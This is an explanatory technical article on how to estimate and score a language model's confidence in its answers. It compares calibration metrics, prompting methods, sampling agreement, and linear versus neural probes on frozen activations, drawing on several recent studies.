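# Estimating language model answer confidence: adapting features versus probing frozen representations

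## What a confidence estimate is and how it is scored

A language model answers a question by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Answer confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Language models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording tells readers little about whether an answer is correct. A reliable confidence estimate helps them decide when to check it.

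One way to get a confidence estimate is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input while the model stays frozen (unchanged). Another is to let training change those activations too, usually through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared the two and found frozen activations insufficient for good performance on open-ended questions. How far to trust that finding depends on what the estimate refers to, who grades the answers, and which score counts as good.

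### The probability of being correct

A confidence estimator predicts P(correct | q, a), or P(correct) for short, which is the probability that a finished answer a to a question q is correct. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", P(correct) should be close to 1 for "Canberra" and close to 0 for "Sydney". Any single answer is either right or wrong, so the estimates can only be checked over many answers. An estimator is calibrated if its estimates match the fraction of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct.

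Language models already attach a probability to every answer, but it measures something else. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along the answer gives the probability of that exact wording:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

"Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but a model divides its probability among them. Longer wordings also tend to get less probability, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice test that gains a synonym of an existing option. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each gets less probability than the original did, although the original is just as correct as before.

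A forecast made before answering is different again. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on computer-terminal tasks, uses forecasts of this kind: each model receives only the task instruction and gives five estimates of its chance of success, and their mean becomes its confidence. Such a forecast averages over all the answers the model might go on to produce:

$$P(\text{success} \mid q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, P(\text{correct} \mid q, a)$$

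Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" in seven runs out of ten and "Sydney" in the other three. Before it answers, it has a 0.7 chance of being correct. Once it has written "Sydney", the confidence estimate for that answer should be close to 0.

### Layers, token positions and representations

The model turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and token position is a representation. Researchers also call its contents features or activations.

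The choice of position matters because a token's vector can reflect only that token and the text before it. A classifier trained on the vector at the last token of the question can therefore only forecast whether the model will answer correctly, without knowledge of the answer it eventually writes. The vector at the last token of the answer can reflect both the question and the answer, so a classifier trained on it can judge that specific answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, recorded activations at both positions in every layer, and mostly used the earlier one because it is available before the model starts to answer. Kapoor and colleagues fed the question and the proposed answer back into the model and used the last layer's features.

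### Graded examples and the errors in them

Trained estimators learn from graded examples, each made up of a question, the model's answer, and a label for whether that answer was correct. To make these examples, Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 questions with known answers from 16 public datasets and had each model answer them by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. They tested mainly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, using both its original multiple-choice form and an open-ended version without the options.

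Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade, but any method of grading free text can make mistakes. Substring matching accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer word for word, so it rejects correct paraphrases. A second language model can compare meanings instead. To test these methods, Kapoor and colleagues had some of their co-authors grade answers by LLaMA-2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, in five subjects. They then measured the difference between the model's accuracy under each automatic method and its accuracy under human grading.

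| Grader | Average | World religions | Philosophy | Anatomy | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring match | 16.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

*Absolute difference from human-graded accuracy, in percentage points.*

GPT-4 came closest on average but did badly on philosophy. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to save time and money. The figures also understate how often individual labels are wrong, because a wrong answer marked right cancels out a right answer marked wrong in the total, while both errors remain in the training data. An estimator trained on these labels learns to predict how the grader will mark an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is correct.

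Grading errors also distort evaluation. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six commercial models on finance questions whose answers were in a folder of documents. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, such as "$8.4M" where the reference had "$8.4 million". Of the answers it marked wrong in the harder condition, 72% had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. Provisional regrading lowered this share to about 50%.

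### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence lies from accuracy. It sorts N answers into B bins by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr|$$

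Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For n₊ correct and n₋ wrong answers with confidences p,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i\,\text{correct}} \; \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j] \Bigr)$$

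Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose an estimator gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are correct. It gives another five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, which count as 1 each. The two answers have equal confidence in 10 pairs, which count as one half each. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 2, which count as 0. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71.

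If all ten answers instead get a confidence of 0.6, the ECE falls to 0, because six of the ten are correct. But every pair is now tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The estimates are well calibrated, but they don't help a user tell which four answers to distrust.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *TCSAlgBench*, which tested whether models could prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest calibration error of the models compared, about 2%, but an automated verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. Low confidence in every proof would produce the same calibration error, and Yang and colleagues point out that the result isn't evidence that the model can tell which few of its proofs would be accepted.

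Conversely, poorly calibrated estimates can still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean forecast over 87 valid problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine (0.103). With an ECE of 0.513, the forecasts were useless as probabilities, but they were still of some help in choosing which problems to try first, since the AUROC was 0.714, about the same as in the worked example.

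Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It needs no bins, and an estimator minimises it in expectation by giving the true probability. In the worked example, it is 0.225 for the estimator that separates the answers and 0.240 for the constant one, which reverses their order under ECE. However, it combines calibration and ranking in one number.

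Poor calibration is often cheap to repair. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's logits, its raw scores before they become probabilities, by a constant T fitted on held-out graded examples. With two classes this means

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A T above 1 pulls every estimate towards 0.5 but leaves their order, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. In the worked example, a T of about 1.6 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.56, which lowers the ECE to about 0.08. Temperature scaling can't remove all of the error, because the answers at 0.6 are right only 40% of the time and no positive T moves 0.6 below 0.5. The correction also depends on the new questions resembling the held-out ones. Kapoor and colleagues fitted temperatures on their general question mixture and then tested on 62 coding problems, a case of distribution shift. An estimate from prompting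 alone had an ECE between 41% and 70% there, depending on the model.

Ranking matters most in selective prediction, where a system passes on only the answers whose confidence meets a threshold and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Coverage is the share of answers that meet the threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 80% accuracy, compared with 60% accuracy when there is no threshold. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), which evaluates a model called Jev alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, applies a 0.9 threshold to the biomedical question set PubMedQA. The models covered 70% to 77% of the questions, with 86% to 88% accuracy on those. On another set, MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning gave 93% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so the same threshold would filter out only 7%.

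### Estimates that need no training

The estimate that takes the least computation is the model's own probability for its answer. This works fairly well for multiple choice, where each option is a single token, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it ranked answers better as models improved. For open-ended answers, the probability again depends on the wording. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, corrects for length but not for paraphrase. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, it generally did not predict correctness on open-ended questions, and stronger models did not fix that.

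Asking the model is the obvious alternative, and researchers do it in two ways. They can add a question such as "True or false?" after the answer and read the probabilities of the two replies,

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

or they can have the model write out a number, its stated confidence. Across the LLaMA and Mistral models that Kapoor and colleagues tested, the calibration of such prompts did not improve with the underlying model. Ranking improved a little, but the best model with prompting alone remained well behind the weakest one after training on graded examples.

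Irrelevant details of the prompt also change the confidence estimate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. When the answer was presented as the model's own, confidence was on average 16 points higher with the true-or-false method and 18 points higher with a written percentage.

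Agreement among samples avoids both wording and self-report. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the weight of the group matching the main answer as its confidence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced the grouping, use it to compute semantic entropy, the spread over groups C of different meaning:

$$H = -\sum_C P(C \mid q)\,\ln P(C \mid q)$$

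Entropy is high when the samples have many different meanings. The method requires ten extra answers per question and up to 45 pairwise comparisons by another model to group them. The result also depends on the sampling settings. With greedy decoding, all ten samples are identical, so confidence is always 1. A model that keeps making the same mistake also gets high confidence, because agreement measures consistency rather than correctness. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, sampling could reach good calibration but ranked answers very poorly. Stated confidence ranked them about as well as the weaker trained estimators, but its calibration was usually poor even after temperature scaling.

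### How overconfident stated confidence still is

Kapoor and colleagues tested models that are now old. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem is partly reduced in newer models, and that calibration depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 or earlier, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. On the hardest items in a lifespan-prediction task, where the true probabilities come from actuarial tables, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues take from research on people, is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence.

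Differences between models are also large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The ECE of their stated confidence ranged from 0.067 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.344 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five models had a worse Brier score than they would have had by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Small models do worst. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-style models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

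More recent frontier models vary in how well calibrated they are. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In the same confidence range, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated with only the relevant documents and 4.6 points overconfident with the full folder. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and used the faulty grader described above. *Jev in Medicine* reports that GPT-6 Sol was 8 to 16 points overconfident on medical questions.

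*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) provides a counterexample. On labelling tasks, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 to 0.075, lower than that of a model designed to return probabilities.

The gap returns on much harder questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the first models tested had calibration errors above 80%. The current top ten have errors between 20% and 57%. These are root-mean-square errors, which weight large gaps more heavily than ECE does, so they can't be compared directly with the other figures. Some of the progress may be superficial. Scale notes that on a test where most models score low, stating lower confidence on every question reduces the error by itself.

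Overconfident models can also contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. In three open-weight model families, Miao and Ungar found that the activations carry a signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence. A probe is meant to read that accuracy signal, and researchers have also trained models to state it.

### Why users need the estimate

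Without an explicit estimate, people infer confidence from how an answer reads. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found a persistent gap between the confidence that a model's default explanations convey to users and the model's internal probabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether showing people a confidence score helps them. They recruited 181 people online, about 20 for each version of the study, to answer 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions each. Most could consult answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and some also saw a confidence score. Depending on the version, the score came from the untrained true-or-false prompt, a trained estimator, or a random number generator.

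With trained scores, participants sided with the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. Random scores had no such effect, and untrained scores varied too little to be of much use. The trained scores mainly helped the weakest participants and barely raised average accuracy. Twenty people per version is too few to estimate the size of this benefit reliably.

The experiment's setting also limits the result. MMLU questions are hard for non-experts, and performance differed most between people who had the model's help and people who had none, so people surer of their own knowledge might use the scores differently. Participants also learned after every question whether the model was right, which let them judge its reliability without any score. Users seldom get that feedback outside an experiment, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could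 matter more there.

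## Reading confidence from frozen representations

A linear probe multiplies each number in a stored representation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training sets only those weights.

### Fitting a probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model answered about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and a second language model graded the answers. For each answer, Xi and colleagues stored the activation h at one layer and one token position, which in this model is a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe estimates

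$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. That makes 5,121 trainable numbers. The sum w·h + b is the log-odds of a correct answer: a value of 0 means a probability of 0.5, 2 means 0.88 and −2 means 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the estimate depends only on how far h lies along it.

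Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average log loss on the graded examples, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. The true probability minimises the expected loss, so a probe tends to be well calibrated on questions like those it was trained on. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, which makes the average estimate on the training data equal the share of correct answers.

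The last step is to rescale the estimates using held-out graded examples, for instance by temperature scaling. Xi and colleagues' probe hardly needed rescaling. On new TriviaQA questions, its raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.178 and 0.825 for the model's stated confidence. On three other sets of factual questions not used in training, the probe's ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078, while that of stated confidence was between 0.436 and 0.661. Rescaling matters more when the type of task changes. On a set of maths problems, the same probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

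The penalty, known as L2 regularisation, is needed because a probe has so many weights. If a representation has more features than there are training examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Penalising large weights makes it harder for the probe to fit such chance patterns. Software often sets the strength of the penalty with a parameter C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured the effect on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.928 without a penalty and 0.952 with C = 0.001. On chat-tuned models, changing C from 1.0, a common default, to 0.001 raised average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. Any comparison between a linear probe and a more elaborate method therefore depends on whether the penalty was tuned.

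### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on validation data. The best layer tends to be in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Lee and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.918 from the last layer, 0.941 from the middle layer and 0.952 from the best layer for each model and dataset. They obtained 0.954 by averaging the probes from the five best layers, which they chose by cross-validation on the training data.

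The exact layer matters little because probes work well across a range of neighboring layers. Xi and colleagues found a plateau at about 60% to 65% of the network's depth, while layers near the output did worse on unfamiliar questions. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) found an even wider plateau on a related task, detecting summaries that contradict their source. In Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, detection was near its best by layer 17 and stayed high through layer 37. Performance probably drops at the end because the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. Kapoor and colleagues' frozen probes read the last layer, so their results may understate what a probe on a better layer can do.

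Xi and colleagues compared seven positions for reading the activation, including the first and last answer tokens and the average over the whole answer. Only the last token before the answer worked reliably across models, datasets and sampling temperatures. The model has finished its reasoning by that point, so the activation can reflect an answer it has already drafted.

Even so, this probe mostly detects whether the model can answer a question correctly, and is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both to the same question. Xi and colleagues computed AUROC only within questions that had received both kinds of answer, and it was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. If the model sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney", the probe will probably give the two answers confidence scores that are too similar. This may not matter much for deciding which questions to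 send to a person, but when the probe was used to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as taking the most common one.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of probes is that they can flag a question before the model has written anything. In their tests on seven older models, confidence measures taken from the output ranked answers better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million parameters. *You Only Think Once* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, combines the two sources by feeding a linear probe a middle-layer activation from the answer and seven measures based on token probabilities.

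### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) were among the first to train a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They built a set of 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of these from tables, creating false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, such as another element's atomic number.

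SAPLMA is a classifier that takes as input a language model's activation at the final token of a sentence. The activations came from five layers of each of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B. The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts or phrasings specific to one topic.

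At each model's best layer, the classifier was right 71% of the time with OPT and 83% with LLaMA 2. Prompting OPT directly with a few labelled examples gave 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The same classifier trained on representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, also reached 54%, so it is unlikely that the classifier could get most of the answers from the wording of the sentences alone.

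The classifier was less accurate on text that a model had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual statements, which three people checked, and about half were true. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The AUROC was as high as 0.76, so part of the problem was the scale of the classifier's scores, which led it to label about 70% of the statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold for each layer, in place of the usual 0.5. The threshold for the best layer averaged 0.88. Accuracy on the remaining statements rose to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which they could not explain.

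Azaria and Mitchell used a neural network without testing whether a linear probe would do as well. Later researchers disagree about whether it would, and the difference between prepared statements and a model's own answers is central to their dispute.

### The case for a simple signal

Lee and colleagues argue that a linear probe is enough. They compared three ways of choosing its direction. The simplest takes the average activation for correct answers, μ₁, and for wrong answers, μ₀, and uses the difference between them:

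$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score} = \delta \cdot h$$

This ignores how much each feature varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies among answers with the same label, and how the features vary together:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Suppose two features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and the averages for correct and wrong answers differ by 1 on both. The first feature has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. The raw difference δ weights both features equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. LDA gives the second feature 16 times the weight of the first and reaches 0.93.

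The difficulty is estimating Σ. With 4,096 features it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The smallest dataset that Lee and colleagues used leaves only about 3,300 training examples once a fifth is set aside for testing. With fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and even with several times as many, errors in the estimate distort w. Shrinkage reduces the problem by mixing the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

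$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\, s I$$

where s is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary LDA, and setting it to 1 gives the raw direction δ again. A standard formula by Ledoit and Wolf chooses α from the data.

Across three models and three datasets, Lee and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.834 from the raw direction, 0.920 from LDA with shrinkage and 0.952 from logistic regression with a strong penalty. All three methods are linear, so the differences come from how well each estimates a single direction. A neural network was within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it.

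Lee and colleagues also found that removing the direction δ from the activations reduced detection to chance. This is weaker evidence that the direction is necessary than they believe, because a linear probe would fail in this way whatever form the signal took. Removing δ makes the two averages identical, and logistic regression then does best by setting every weight to zero. The close match between the linear probe and the neural network supports their view much better.

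Other work also suggests that neural networks have little or no advantage over linear probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a difference of at most 0.01 in AUROC between the two in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), where probes predict which misconception lies behind an error, the neural network did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, with 600 training examples, neural networks have clearly higher calibration error, probably because they overfit.

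Lee and colleagues' figures are seriously limited as evidence about answer confidence because the correct and incorrect answers came from the datasets, not from the models. In a small pilot study on 817 examples, the researchers applied the direction learned from supplied answers to answers the model had generated. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, which is no better than guessing. A probe retrained on generated answers might do well, but the pilot did not include one.

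### Shortcuts

A probe can score well without detecting correctness if it detects another property of the text that correlates with it. Suppose a model's correct answers on one dataset are shorter than its wrong ones. A probe that measures length will look accurate on that dataset but fail on one where correct answers are longer. Answers supplied by a dataset can cause the same problem, because whoever wrote the false ones may have used a different style.

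Lee and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, so it can't explain the AUROC of 0.952, though style and other properties that are harder to measure might. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the reported progress in detecting false answers to the way researchers build the tests. Feeding models prewritten text inflated AUROC by as much as 0.43 in four of the six collections it examined, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the tests controlled for this. Trained probes did better than most methods, with two reaching 0.91 on one collection, but no method exceeded 0.57 on another.

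Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove shortcuts by changing what the probe predicts. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, using three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe reads the activation at that word and predicts whether the word matches the facts. This gives four kinds of example, because the answer can be correct or incorrect and either word can follow it.

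| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 (agrees) |
| Correct | False | 0 (disagrees) |
| Wrong | True | 0 (disagrees) |
| Wrong | False | 1 (agrees) |

Every answer appears with both words, once with label 1 and once with label 0, so the answer's length, its style and the difficulty of the question can't predict the label alone. The appended word can't either, because Bhandari and colleagues balanced the four groups. To predict the label, a probe has to combine the word with something about the answer.

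The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, then tested without retraining on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For comparison, conventional probes were trained to predict whether an answer was correct from its last token.

| Model | Test set | Four-class labels, neural network | Four-class labels, best linear probe | Correct/incorrect labels, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
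| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.672 | 0.585 |

*AUROC in Bhandari and colleagues' tests. The linear column gives whichever of three linear probes did best on that test set.*

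On Gemma and Llama, the conventional probe did better on TriviaQA and worse on the unfamiliar questions, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts that hold only for TriviaQA. Across the three models, four-class labels gave the best results in five of the six transfer tests.

The exception is Qwen on PopQA, where the conventional probe was slightly ahead and all three linear probes beat the neural network. The best linear probe used the raw difference between averages, which had been almost useless on TriviaQA. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that grading may be partly responsible, because models often asked which person an ambiguous name in PopQA referred to, and the grader marked those replies as wrong. But this happened more often with Llama (22% of replies) than with Qwen (16%), and Llama's results followed the general pattern, so the exception remains largely unexplained.

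Besides using different labels, the four-class probes read a different token, and the two kinds of probe often had test sets of different sizes. Bhandari and colleagues report only one training run for most of the neural networks, so a small difference, such as 0.710 versus 0.694, may not be meaningful.

### Why the two studies disagree

On TriviaQA, Bhandari and colleagues' neural networks beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. Lee and colleagues had found no difference, but the two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

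| | Lee and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Supplied by the datasets | Written by the model |
| Label | Factual or hallucinated | Whether an appended word agrees with the facts |
| Training examples | About 3,300 to 16,000 | 643,000 to 1.22 million |
| Models in the linear comparison | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| Neural network's lead in AUROC | −0.002 to 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

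Lee and colleagues suggest that linear methods can look worse than they are when the covariance is poorly estimated. Bhandari and colleagues tested this and found that fitting LDA on all their data instead of 20,000 examples raised its AUROC by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, so the concern was justified. But with the full data, shrinkage changed the result by at most 0.01, and the neural network was still well ahead.

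The amount of data more plausibly explains why a neural network did no better than a linear probe, or did worse, in some studies. A neural network has many more weights and needs more examples to train them. Those studies used between a few hundred and about 20,000 examples, where the number is known.

The four-class labels may also favour neural networks. Suppose the activation contains one signal c that is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another signal t that is +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label depends on the product c × t, and any weighted sum of c and t predicts that product at chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already combined the two signals. A neural network can combine them itself, which may explain part of its lead even if correctness is a perfectly linear signal.

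The same ability weakens the protection against shortcuts. If long answers are usually wrong, then the appended word is usually right in "long answer, False" and "short answer, True", and a neural network can learn to combine length with that word. The balanced labels rule out this shortcut for a linear probe but not for a neural network. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the possibility in their limitations. Their evidence against shortcuts is therefore the transfer to new questions.

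Neither study answers the question that matters for answer confidence, which is whether a neural network with plenty of data beats a well-regularised linear probe at predicting whether a model's own answers are correct. Xi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.948 shows that a linear probe can do very well on a model's own answers, at least when the score includes comparisons between answers to different questions. A linear probe is the sensible default with a few thousand graded examples, but a neural network is worth trying with hundreds of thousands.

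A simple signal may also fail to generalize across datasets. Lee and colleagues compared the directions δ from different datasets using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.85 for directions from two halves of the same dataset, but only about 0.12 for directions from different datasets. Even after being adapted with 500 examples from a new dataset, a probe reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on that dataset from the start.

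Bhandari and colleagues found a related problem when they compressed Gemma's activations. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the neural network kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on PopQA. A very compact signal can therefore look sufficient on familiar questions but be inadequate for others.

### Probes on forecasting models

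Questions about future events avoid some of these problems, because nobody can have written the false answers in advance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to make forecasts. The model receives a question, often with several news articles, and writes its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

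Their main probe doesn't read a single token. It pools the activations X from all N tokens, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, in a way that captures how features vary together:

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

L and R are small trainable matrices, and a weighted sum of the entries of φ(X) gives the log-odds. This probe has more weights than a simple linear one and is not linear in the activations, but the language model stays frozen. Sarfati and colleagues read layer 21 of 36 and did no rescaling. They used held-out questions only to decide when to stop training and which probe to keep.

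On 3,020 forecasts for 302 questions, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence (ECE of 0.044 versus 0.093) but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.756 versus 0.758). This makes it doubtful that the activations contained useful information missing from the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. An adjustment fitted on held-out forecasts could correct much of this consistent overconfidence without access to the activations.

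Two other models provide stronger evidence. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.255 and 0.691 for stated confidence. The AUROC advantage remained when Sarfati and colleagues left out cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe cut ECE from 0.287 to 0.054, but its AUROC advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

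Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with rescaled stated confidence on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated probabilities. The stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which was based on token probabilities.

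### The case for leaving the model frozen

A frozen probe takes very little compute to train. Researchers run the model over the graded examples once, store the activations, and can then try every layer and regularization penalty without running it again. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one GPU to score all layers of a model with 5,000 examples. A linear probe's few thousand weights also limit how badly it can overfit, which matters when people have to grade the answers by hand.

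Using the probe also takes almost no computation. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion arithmetic operations for each token it processes. A linear probe on its activations needs about 10,000 operations per answer, less than a millionth of the computation for one token. The model already produced the activations while writing the answer, so it doesn't have to process the text again. Sampling ten more answers to measure agreement multiplies the computation needed to answer by about eleven.

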